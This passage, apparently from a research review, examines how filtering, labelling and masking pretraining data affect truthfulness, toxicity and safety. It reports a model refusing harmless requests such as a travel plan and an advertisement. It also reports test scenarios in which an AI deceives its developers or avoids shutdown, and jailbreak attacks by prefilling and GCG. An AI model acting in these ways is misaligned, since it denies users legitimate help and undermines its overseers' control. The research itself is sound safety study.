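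These answers matter for truthfulness because the models used material from other subjects in their training data instead of responding "I don't know." Their chat training had taught them to answer questions but not to admit ignorance, so a better-trained assistant might do this less.

### Recognising and refusing medical questions

To test recognition, Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model to classify single tokens as medical or not, using about two million labelled tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered one, except on small token-filtered models.

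To test control, they then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in a single sentence and to answer other requests normally. The health questions were common consumer searches. The other requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset from which they had removed medical questions. They counted refusals on new questions of both kinds and repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds.

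The token-removal model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model and refused other requests at nearly the same rate. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model and also answered the other requests. Document filtering gave the worst result because the model refused harmless requests almost as often as health questions, so it had apparently learned to refuse in general.

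The advantage of token removal may be smaller than it looks. If one model refused twice as many questions as another, the second refused at most half of all the questions, so the refusal training cannot have been very thorough. More refusal training might have closed the gap. The three seeds cover only the refusal training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

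The poor result for document filtering depended partly on how the models had to refuse. In a second version of the test, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few harmless requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on health questions. Token removal was again clearly ahead.

Document filtering did worst in the main test, which is still odd because that model was trained on less medical text than the unfiltered model but more than the token-removal model. Refusal training may work well when a model has learned a subject thoroughly or hardly at all, and less well in between. Document filtering leaves in medical words that appear on many non-medical pages, which may make it harder for the model to learn which questions to refuse. This explanation is speculative, and the single-token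 result is some evidence against it. If it is right, falsehood filters could have the same problem, because they would leave a lot of false text behind and so resemble document filtering more than token removal.

### Distinctions within medicine

A third test used probes to distinguish medical preprints about neurology from those about infectious disease, all taken from medRxiv. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered model, although they were about as good at distinguishing either subject from non-medical text. Probes on the document-filtered model did as well as those on the unfiltered one, perhaps because the documents left in its training data still contained many medical words.

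Rathi and Radford ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters. The gap in the first test shrank as models grew, so the gap in this test might too.

They use the result to explain why their findings differ from those on toxicity, where filtering made models somewhat worse at identifying toxic text. If a filter removes a whole subject, a model can learn to refuse that subject by distinguishing tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. A model can't do this after toxicity filtering, because most words that appear in abuse also appear in harmless text.

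The explanation fits the three tests, but it is not well established. Nobody has filtered a tone and a subject from the same corpus and compared the results, and the evidence on distinctions within a subject comes from very small models. The explanation also implies that removing a subject limits control over how the model handles different questions within it. A model that has read almost nothing about medicine may learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would probably struggle to answer questions about headaches while refusing questions about poisons.

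### Why falsehood resembles the harder case

Rathi and Radford did not filter out false statements, so their results apply to falsehood only by inference. "Antibiotics kill bacteria" and "Antibiotics kill viruses" share a topic and differ in one common word. If a filter removed every instance of the second sentence, the remaining text would still mention antibiotics and viruses frequently, often on the same page, so every word in the false sentence would be familiar to the model. Telling the two sentences apart should therefore be at least as hard as telling neurology from infectious disease, where the vocabulary differs.

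An unfamiliar combination of familiar words could be a clue that a statement is false, but an unreliable one. A model trained on accurate text would give "viruses" a low probability after "antibiotics kill". The simplest circuit in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy models compares a statement with the memorised fact in a similar way, and it formed even without false examples. In real text, though, many true statements are also improbable, such as an obscure date or the surprising fact about Mercury in Wen and colleagues' test. A model trained to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar would refuse to confirm these, and it would not refuse a false statement that sounds likely.

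Some false beliefs do have their own vocabulary. People rarely use the word "chemtrails" except to promote the conspiracy theory or debunk it. A filter that removed every page containing the word might make the theory as unfamiliar to the model as medicine was in these experiments, and refusal training might then work well. But the filter would also remove the pages that explain why the theory is wrong. The model could decline to discuss chemtrails and still be unable to correct someone who believes in them. A developer may want only refusal for dangerous knowledge, but a truthful assistant usually has to answer.

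Filter errors would probably also do more harm when filtering falsehoods than when filtering a subject. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and deleting more text, because a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. In the medical case, the extra deletions fall mostly on other subjects. A falsehood filter with a low threshold would delete true statements about the same things as the false ones, and the model needs those true statements to answer correctly.

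### Removing dual-use biology from a larger model

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested subject filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers removed text on dual-use biology, knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main corpus and 9% of those in midtraining, a shorter final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. A weaker filter passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which let about half of them through.

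O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions, but many were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all chose the right answer to 405 questions when shown only the answer options. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% and 35%, while random guessing would score 25%. In a harder version, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance, and the unfiltered model scored 36%.

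General ability hardly changed. With the weaker filter, the MMLU score fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, while scores on three tests of reading and common sense rose by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The filtered models were also much more resistant to later training meant to restore the missing knowledge than models whose developers had added safeguards only after pretraining.

The filter removed the models' knowledge of the facts, but the models could still use those facts when the prompt supplied them. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

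This is a weakness for a developer who wants to keep biological knowledge out of reach, but it is encouraging for truthfulness, because a prompt or a search tool that supplies a reliable source could repair some of the gaps a filter leaves. However, the abstracts always contained the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test their models with misleading sources. A web search also returns pages that are wrong, and a model trained on little text about a subject has little knowledge to check them against.

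### Adding deliberately false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false text to the filtered corpus. They reasoned that if filtering out dangerous knowledge makes it harder to restore, training on false information might make it harder still. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite papers on dual-use biology. In the subtle version, it replaced numbers, organisms and technical terms with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. In the crude version, it kept the subject of each passage but replaced the content with garbled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the midtraining data.

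Adding the false documents had no clear benefit over filtering alone. On multiple-choice questions, the models learned the real facts slightly more slowly in later training. On other tests, the false documents often raised the models' scores, although the researchers had expected them to fall.

False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models got better at guessing. Reading a lot of text that resembled biology may have made it easier to spot which answer sounded right. For the subtle version, Claude was also told to leave common knowledge unchanged, so those documents still contained some true biology, which may have helped too.

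The researchers also suspect that the models never formed coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each document separately and the errors were inconsistent with each other. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that small models prefer correct answers to random errors, but mostly not to errors that follow a rule. If that holds at scale, scattered mistakes in a corpus may do limited damage, and a falsehood filter should target misinformation that many pages repeat in the same form.

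The experiment is weak evidence about whether false text improves control, because O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of biology but not whether they could recognise false statements or whether steering towards the truth worked better. Two models could score the same on the biology questions even if one had a clearer truth direction.

### Removing or adding text about AI behaviour

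*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, compares filtering out text about AI with adding examples of AI behavior. The researchers used models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, with that study's unfiltered pretrained model as a baseline. They used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems and of hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. For other versions, they kept the whole corpus and added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the training text, that showed AI systems acting either badly (negative documents) or well (positive documents) in high-stakes situations.

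The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it scenarios with two options. One was misaligned, meaning the AI would pursue its own aims against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option. The last column gives results after supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

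| Pretraining text about AI | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, new scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Negative examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Positive examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, positive examples added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

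In the base models, filtering helped, but positive examples helped much more. Adding negative examples throughout training raised misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the covered scenarios and made no difference on the new ones. Filtering added little once a model had been trained on the positive examples. However, the positive examples lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks after post-training from 49% to 45%, while filtering alone lowered it to 48%.

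The benefit of filtering is less certain than it appears from the table. The unfiltered base model scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50%. Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could therefore come from how they handled the question format.

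A personality test also gave the opposite result. The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant traits such as psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to chance. Filtering out a subject may leave a model with no clear tendency, so its behavior depends more on the test.

### What survived post-training

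All the models received the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in the fine-tuning stage. This post-training reduced the advantage of filtering from 14 percentage points to 6, and the advantage of positive examples from 36 points to 25. Adding positive examples to the corpus therefore had a larger and more lasting effect than filtering it.

The model given negative examples throughout pretraining behaved worst of the four main base models, but after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan text, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct later. This result is the best support in these three studies for keeping bad examples in the corpus.

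That support is fragile, however. When Tice and colleagues added negative examples only in midtraining, the model still chose the misaligned option 42% of the time after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model did. Adding them in a short extra stage after midtraining gave 43%. Early exposure may help while late exposure harms, but nobody has a tested explanation of why. In the model given negative examples throughout, the rate of misaligned answers fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this drop, and they did not repeat their pretraining runs with different random seeds, so chance may account for some of the result.

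The scenarios include deception and flattery, which are related to truthfulness, but they test which action a model picks for an AI character, not whether the model answers factual questions correctly. If the results carry over to truthfulness, they probably apply more to a model's propensity to be truthful than to its knowledge.

Many of the positive documents also show an AI considering the misaligned option and then rejecting it, so they present that option as wrong. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about either choice. For falsehood, the closest equivalent would be a page that debunks a misconception, and adding such pages might improve truthfulness more than deleting false ones.

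## Keeping bad text but labelling or masking it

Pages that debunk misconceptions label false claims as false, but most false or toxic text on the web has no such label. A developer can add one before training, or change how the model is trained so that it processes the text without learning to produce it. Either method might avoid having to choose between a model that repeats bad text and one that recognises it poorly. Several groups have tested such methods on toxic and harmful text in pretraining and compared them with filtering, mostly with good results. For false text, nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning, and correct labels are much harder to get.

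### Early experiments with labels

In conditional training, the developer labels each piece of text as good or bad and later prompts the model with the "good" label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this method with filtering and three others. They scored every sentence of a 3.3-billion-token corpus with a toxicity classifier, put a "good" or "bad" label in front of each sentence based on its score, and pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on the labelled text. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, each after its own label. To get civil text, the researchers prompted it with the "good" label.

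The average toxicity score of the output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. For the filtered model, Korbak and colleagues deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering reduced toxicity less than conditional training did and harmed general ability more. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the conditional model did slightly better than the ordinary one and the filtered model did worse.

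They ran the same comparison on personal data and on violations of a style guide for Python code. Filtering was the best method for avoiding style violations, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on both tasks. A weakness of all these results is that the same classifier or rule labelled the training text and scored the output, so a model could have learned what the classifier misses as well as what it catches.

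Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the markers are needed from the start by switching ordinary models to marked text partway through pretraining. For personal data, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels in plain language. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. In one version, they put a toxicity score at the start of some samples. In another, they added a sentence, such as one stating that the text is a non-toxic post. The filtered version replaced the 4.1% of samples with scores of at least 0.5 by non-toxic ones, so filtering did not change the amount of training text. The table gives changes relative to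 ordinary pretraining, averaged over four combinations of model size (357 million or 1.3 billion parameters) and amount of text. Toxic output means that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Probability of toxic output | Detection of offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with replacement | −17% | +2.5% |
| Toxicity scores, with a low score in the prompt | −54% | +1.4% |
| Instructions, with a non-toxic instruction in the prompt | −61% | +1.3% |

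Nearly all the benefit of the instructions depended on including one in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. A filtered model has no such label to include. But Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone who prompts a model trained with these labels using the toxic one will get more toxic text.

The filtered models improved the most at detecting toxic text, although the researchers had expected filtering to weaken detection. In a separate test, they deleted whole documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. The lack of toxic examples can't easily explain both results, because both filters used the same threshold. The deleted documents were only 2.5% of the total, which also seems too little to cause an 8% drop. The detection scores of such small models may vary a lot between training runs. In models with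 8.3 billion parameters, detection improved by 11.5% with filtering and 12.7% with instructions. These experiments are good evidence that labels make toxic output easier to control than filtering does, but they show no clear advantage for labels in detection.

### Leaving risky words out of the loss

With conditional training, a model still learns to write bad sentences and will write them if given the wrong marker. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* by keeping high-risk tokens in the text but not training the model to predict them.

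In ordinary pretraining, the loss for a document is the sum of −log p(x_i | x_<i) over its tokens, where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability that the model gives to token x_i after reading the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues give each token a label l_i, which is 1 for high-risk tokens and 0 for all others, and minimise

L = −Σ [(1 − l_i) log p(x_i | x_<i) + l_i f(x_i | x_<i)]

For high-risk tokens, the function f replaces the usual term in the loss. In the masked version, f is 0, so these tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p(x_i | x_<i)), so the loss grows as the model gives a high-risk token a higher probability.

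Suppose each word in the invented sentence "The commenter called her an idiot and later apologised" is one token, and only "idiot" is marked as high-risk. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 and "apologised" 0.05, the losses, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Training | Loss on "idiot" | Effect on the probability of "idiot" | Loss on "apologised" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.61 | Raises it | 3.00 |
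| Masked | 0 | No direct effect | 3.00 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.22 | Lowers it | 3.00 |

All three methods train the model to predict "apologised", and "idiot" is a useful clue for that because people often apologise after an insult. Training therefore encourages the model to represent the word as an insult, even if the model never learns to produce it. A filter would delete the sentence, so the model would learn neither to represent the insult nor to produce it. In the actual experiment, a classifier labelled whole sentences, so the model learned about a toxic sentence mainly by predicting the harmless ones after it. Rathi and Radford also used masking, on medical words, but they wanted the model to lose the medical knowledge.

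Wang and colleagues took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, whose corpus had already been filtered for toxicity, and trained it on another 4 billion tokens. In most versions, about 5% of these tokens came from Reddit discussions that had failed the filter. They trained one version normally on all of this text. For another, they removed the toxic sentences from the Reddit text, which amounts to plain filtering. They trained each version three times, measured toxicity with Real Toxicity Prompts, and tested recognition of toxicity with probes trained on 8,000 comments.

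Normal training on the toxic text made the model's output much more toxic. The original model, which had seen none of the Reddit text, produced the least toxic output but was the worst at recognizing toxic text, and training it on only the non-toxic sentences did not improve its recognition. Models trained with either modified loss recognized toxic text better than the model trained normally on it, and their output was much less toxic. Both differences remained after instruction tuning, which improved recognition in every model.

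The model trained on non-toxic Reddit sentences is close to the control that the 4chan experiment lacked, since its extra text came from the same discussions. It recognised toxicity no better than the original model, so informal conversation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, although this model was trained on less than half as much Reddit text as the others. In a smaller test with up to 320 million toxic tokens, adding more toxic text kept improving the masked model's recognition of toxicity and raised its toxic output only slightly.

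The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) of 17.9 instead of 17.2 for the filtered version. Penalising a harmless sentence by mistake also does more damage than ignoring it, so Wang and colleagues applied this loss only to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99. They measured what the models wrote and recognised but did not steer the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking makes a model easier to correct.

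Masking would be harder to apply to false text. In a second experiment, which used only fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it still learned the facts from the unmasked words around the names, and it answered 21% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

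The same thing would probably happen with a hoax. If a developer masks only the sentence that calls the moon landing a fake, the model still learns to write the next sentence, which might explain that a studio fan moved the flag. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask everything that follows from the false claim, which is almost all of a page written to persuade. Masking suits a debunking page much better, because the model reads the false claim but learns to write only the correction.

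### Rewriting and warning tags

Maini and colleagues combined several methods in the 1.7-billion-parameter models whose safety training was weaker after strict filtering. Two classifiers scored each document's risk from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. A language model then rewrote risky documents to keep the facts and explain the harm. For example, it turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers also used the most harmful documents to make dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then articles that teach the same moral lesson.

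The researchers added these materials one at a time and repeated the test of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics. The requests succeeded 43.8% of the time with strict filtering alone, 33.6% with rewriting, 25.1% after refusals were added, and 20.0% after moral lessons were added. Each step also added new kinds of text, and the researchers tested only one order, so the size of each drop is a rough guide to what that material contributes. Still, explaining harmful text worked much better than only removing it.

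Finally, the researchers added a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, but never in safe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure uses the tag to avoid unsafe continuations. It keeps several candidate texts, checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and picks the most likely text from the rest. With tags, the rate of successful harmful requests fell to about 8%.

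Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only in fine-tuning, and concluded from the resulting rate of about 30% that tags need to be part of pretraining. That rate is about four times the rate with tags in pretraining, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of tagging early. The model with late tags had gone through standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons. Late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8%, and early tags lowered it by about 12 points, from 20.0%. Early tags still look better, especially in relative terms.

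None of these measurements covers truthfulness, although the refusal dialogues include requests for disinformation. The rewriting step could be useful for false text, because Maini and colleagues instructed the language model to explain why a statement may mislead. To do this reliably, the model would have to identify false statements, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama they used would miss many errors and might add some of its own.

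### Safety comments throughout the text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, put a short comment after each segment of up to 100 words, whereas a warning tag at a random position may come before the passage it refers to. The comment gave a small classifier's verdict on the segment, "safe" or "unsafe", and the kind of harm if it was unsafe. They inserted an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict. The model still learns to write unsafe passages, but it also learns to label them and stop.

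They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The comments helped even before fine-tuning. When given harmful texts to complete, the base model trained with comments complied 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the one trained without them.

After fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, so the researchers tested them with attacks. They used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues, and GCG, the automated attack from the 4chan experiment. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and DirectHarm4, depending on which stage of training included the comments.

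| Comments included in | Prefilling | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 36% | 21% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 60% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning only | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Both stages | 7% | 2% | 3% |

Comments in pretraining alone did not protect the fine-tuned model, evidently because ordinary fine-tuning taught it to answer without them. Most of the improvement came from comments in fine-tuning, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by two fifths to four fifths. With comments in both stages, the model identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when only fine-tuning included them, but its precision fell from 98% to 95%. The benefit appeared at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

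The protection depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can mix a few of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and make every answer begin with a comment. Li, Tang and colleagues found that, with these measures, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, as with a model whose weights are public, the rates were 21% and 80%.

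They also compared the method with filtering and rewriting in an invented medical world, where they could define exactly what counted as harmful. The text could state that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but the model was not supposed to tell anyone which drug would cause it. Filtering removed every statement that went from the bad outcome to the drug, but the filtered model still named such drugs in 31% of prefilling attacks, because it could work them out from the statements about side effects. The rate was 43% when the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings and 8% with comments. Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

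Filtering out false text has a similar problem, because a model can still combine true statements into a false one. A model that learned to check its own text might catch some of these errors, but the comments come from a classifier with 600 million parameters, which is probably too small to assess most factual claims.

The same paper tested Maini and colleagues' released model and found that it refused too much. It turned down requests to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style and to write a diaper advertisement. On ordinary requests, a judge rated 89% of its answers as helpful, compared with 94% for a standard model and 96% for the model with comments. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 13%, about half the score of the other two. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem, but they had tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which their refusal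 data may have prepared the model for. The models also had different instruction data, so the filtering and rewriting may not be the cause. Over-refusal would matter for truthfulness because a model that has learned to warn about false claims could also start rejecting true ones.

### Learning which sources are reliable

The labels so far came from a classifier that judged each passage. For facts, a label could instead identify the source, and the model could learn from the rest of its data which sources tend to be right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on invented names for famous people.

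In the first stage, the model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the same invented names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings with no initial meaning. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag did not. For example, if the definition of xyz had the reliable tag, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new names with the same tags, but with no questions that could confirm or contradict them.

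When the researchers then asked the model about the new names, its answers agreed more often with definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The tag therefore affected how much the model learned from a statement, not just how it continued text containing the tag. This is close to what a developer would want from truth labels, because users' questions won't contain the label.

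Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained models on data in which the tags were right only 95% of the time. These models learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though questions and answers in the training data showed which were correct. A false statement with a trusted label could therefore do more damage than the same statement without a label. When asked directly whom a name stood for, models answered more accurately from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this result, but it suggests that the models may mostly have learned to discount the unreliable tag.

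The effect appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew with size. It was weak but clear in a very small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it doesn't require pretraining on natural text. But all the datasets were artificial, and real sources are rarely wrong about everything.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested sources that are right only part of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news outlets described each chatbot differently, and for 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

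| How often the better outlet was right | How often the model gave its description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model almost always chose the outlet with the better record, rather than copying each outlet in proportion to its record. This is the best strategy if nothing else is known about a claim, but it also means the model repeats nearly all of that outlet's mistakes. The test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model act on the more reliable description, the early results were inconclusive.

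### Web addresses as labels in pretraining

Most web documents already come with a source label in their web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The loss covered only the document, so the model used the name but did not learn to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10%, because a model trained only on text with names did worse on text without them.

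Unlike the studies of toxicity labels, this one included TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The researchers pretrained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, except for one model that they trained on 50% more text. They also trained a model on text from a stricter quality filter, which kept the top 70% of a larger pool.

| Pretraining | TruthfulQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
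|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| Stricter quality filter | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| 50% more text | 37.8% | 56.7% |
| Website names | 38.5% | 56.7% |

Labelling text with website names scored less than one point higher on truthfulness than filtering, and adding the names took almost no extra resources. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and the researchers trained each model once, so even a three-point gain over standard training could easily be due to chance. Training on more text raised the score almost as much, which suggests that much of the gain came from general improvement in the model.

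Putting a site's address in the prompt also gave some control over the finished model. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when each followed the address of a trivia site, compared with 54.7% without an address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Starting from Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. The addresses don't have to be real. When the researchers invented a suitable one for each benchmark, the average score rose by half a point, while the same addresses made almost no difference to the standard model.

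Gao and colleagues found that scrambled web addresses, which reveal nothing about the site, could replace real ones in training. They conclude that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This fits Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that a model learns about truth by grouping truthful sources. However, Gao and colleagues' tests with different addresses covered school science and common sense. It would be more informative to test whether a trusted address makes the model less likely to repeat misconceptions.

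### Pairing false claims with corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, come closest to testing labelled falsehoods directly. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, and paired each with a correction. They then fine-tuned four models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters each, on a mix of these pairs (5% of the data) and about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers. They wanted the models to reject false claims and give the corrections.

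Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76% of 200 new false claims, up from 46%. The average score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, fell by half a point. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% of those about science and 62% of those about politics, so it had evidently learned something beyond the specific claims in its training data.

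The researchers also varied the share of false claims in the data for one of the models, Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues attribute the gains to the labelled falsehoods, but the first row is the original model, not one fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the false claims from that of fine-tuning in general. Joshi and colleagues had raised Alpaca's TruthfulQA score by more with true answers only. Still, the steady rise between 2% and 10% suggests that the false claims contributed something.

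The rejection rate is hard to interpret because a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Every claim in the set of pairs was false, so the model could have learned to deny any claim on a controversial subject. A better test would add an equal number of true claims that sound doubtful and count how many the model rejects. At a share of 20%, the model rejected more false claims than at 10% but scored lower on TruthfulQA and MMLU, as one would expect if it had started to reject too much.

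Even if the result holds, it is about post-training. It shows that a developer can improve truthfulness after pretraining with a small set of labelled falsehoods, whatever the corpus contained. It doesn't show that the same falsehoods would have been useful in the corpus, or that a filtered model would have learned less from the pairs. To find out, researchers would have to give the same fine-tuning to models pretrained with and without false text.

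### Who would supply the truth labels

In the experiments on toxic and harmful text, labels generally worked better when they were present from the start of pretraining, so the fine-tuning results may understate what truth labels could do. But Pythia had already learned who Cleopatra was when Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned it, so it could compare definitions with what it had learned. Early in pretraining, a model has learned almost nothing, and it may learn less from a label on a claim.

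A pretraining test needs labels for a large corpus. Raza and colleagues relied on professional fact-checkers to label their 1,611 claims, but it would be impossible for fact-checkers to label the nearly one trillion claims in a corpus like Reflection's.

Labelling only some of the text could reduce the number of searches needed. Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled only about 35% of their samples and left the rest unchanged. A developer could label only claims that a strong model can check with confidence, or only those on subjects where errors do the most harm. Labelling one claim in a thousand would take under a billion searches. So few labels might not be enough, though, since Prabhumoye and colleagues got weaker results when they labelled fewer of the non-toxic samples.

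Wrong labels are a more serious problem than missing ones. If a filter wrongly flags a true sentence, the model loses one example of a fact that probably appears elsewhere, but a wrong label trains the model to treat the fact as false. Truth labels also go out of date, and on disputed questions someone has to decide what counts as true. Raza and colleagues would limit the labels to clearly discredited claims and leave contested ones to human reviewers. This seems sensible, but it leaves out many of the questions where users most need careful answers.

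Labelling text with its source avoids these decisions, because nobody has to judge individual claims. But the model then has to learn which sources are reliable from how well they agree with the rest of its training data. That works when errors are scattered and most sources are right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model trained this way, because many texts support them consistently. A site that repeats a popular misconception would then look more reliable than one that corrects it.

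## What training on false statements does to answers

A model trained on scattered errors still tends to give the right answer, but a falsehood that many texts repeat in the same form can compete with the truth or displace it. Most experiments showing this measure only the model's answers. A few also test whether the model can recognise a falsehood from its training text, or whether later training can correct it.

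### Why one wrong answer is a poor yardstick

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, half of them correct and half wrong. In one version, the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style favoured the correct ones.

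The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth when errors take many forms. Suppose a corpus gives 17 × 6 as 102 half of the time and splits the other half evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives 102 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. When the test compares 102 with one wrong answer, 102 has 91% of their combined probability (50/55). But the ten wrong answers together are as probable as 102, so the model has no preference for truth.

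Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer i))

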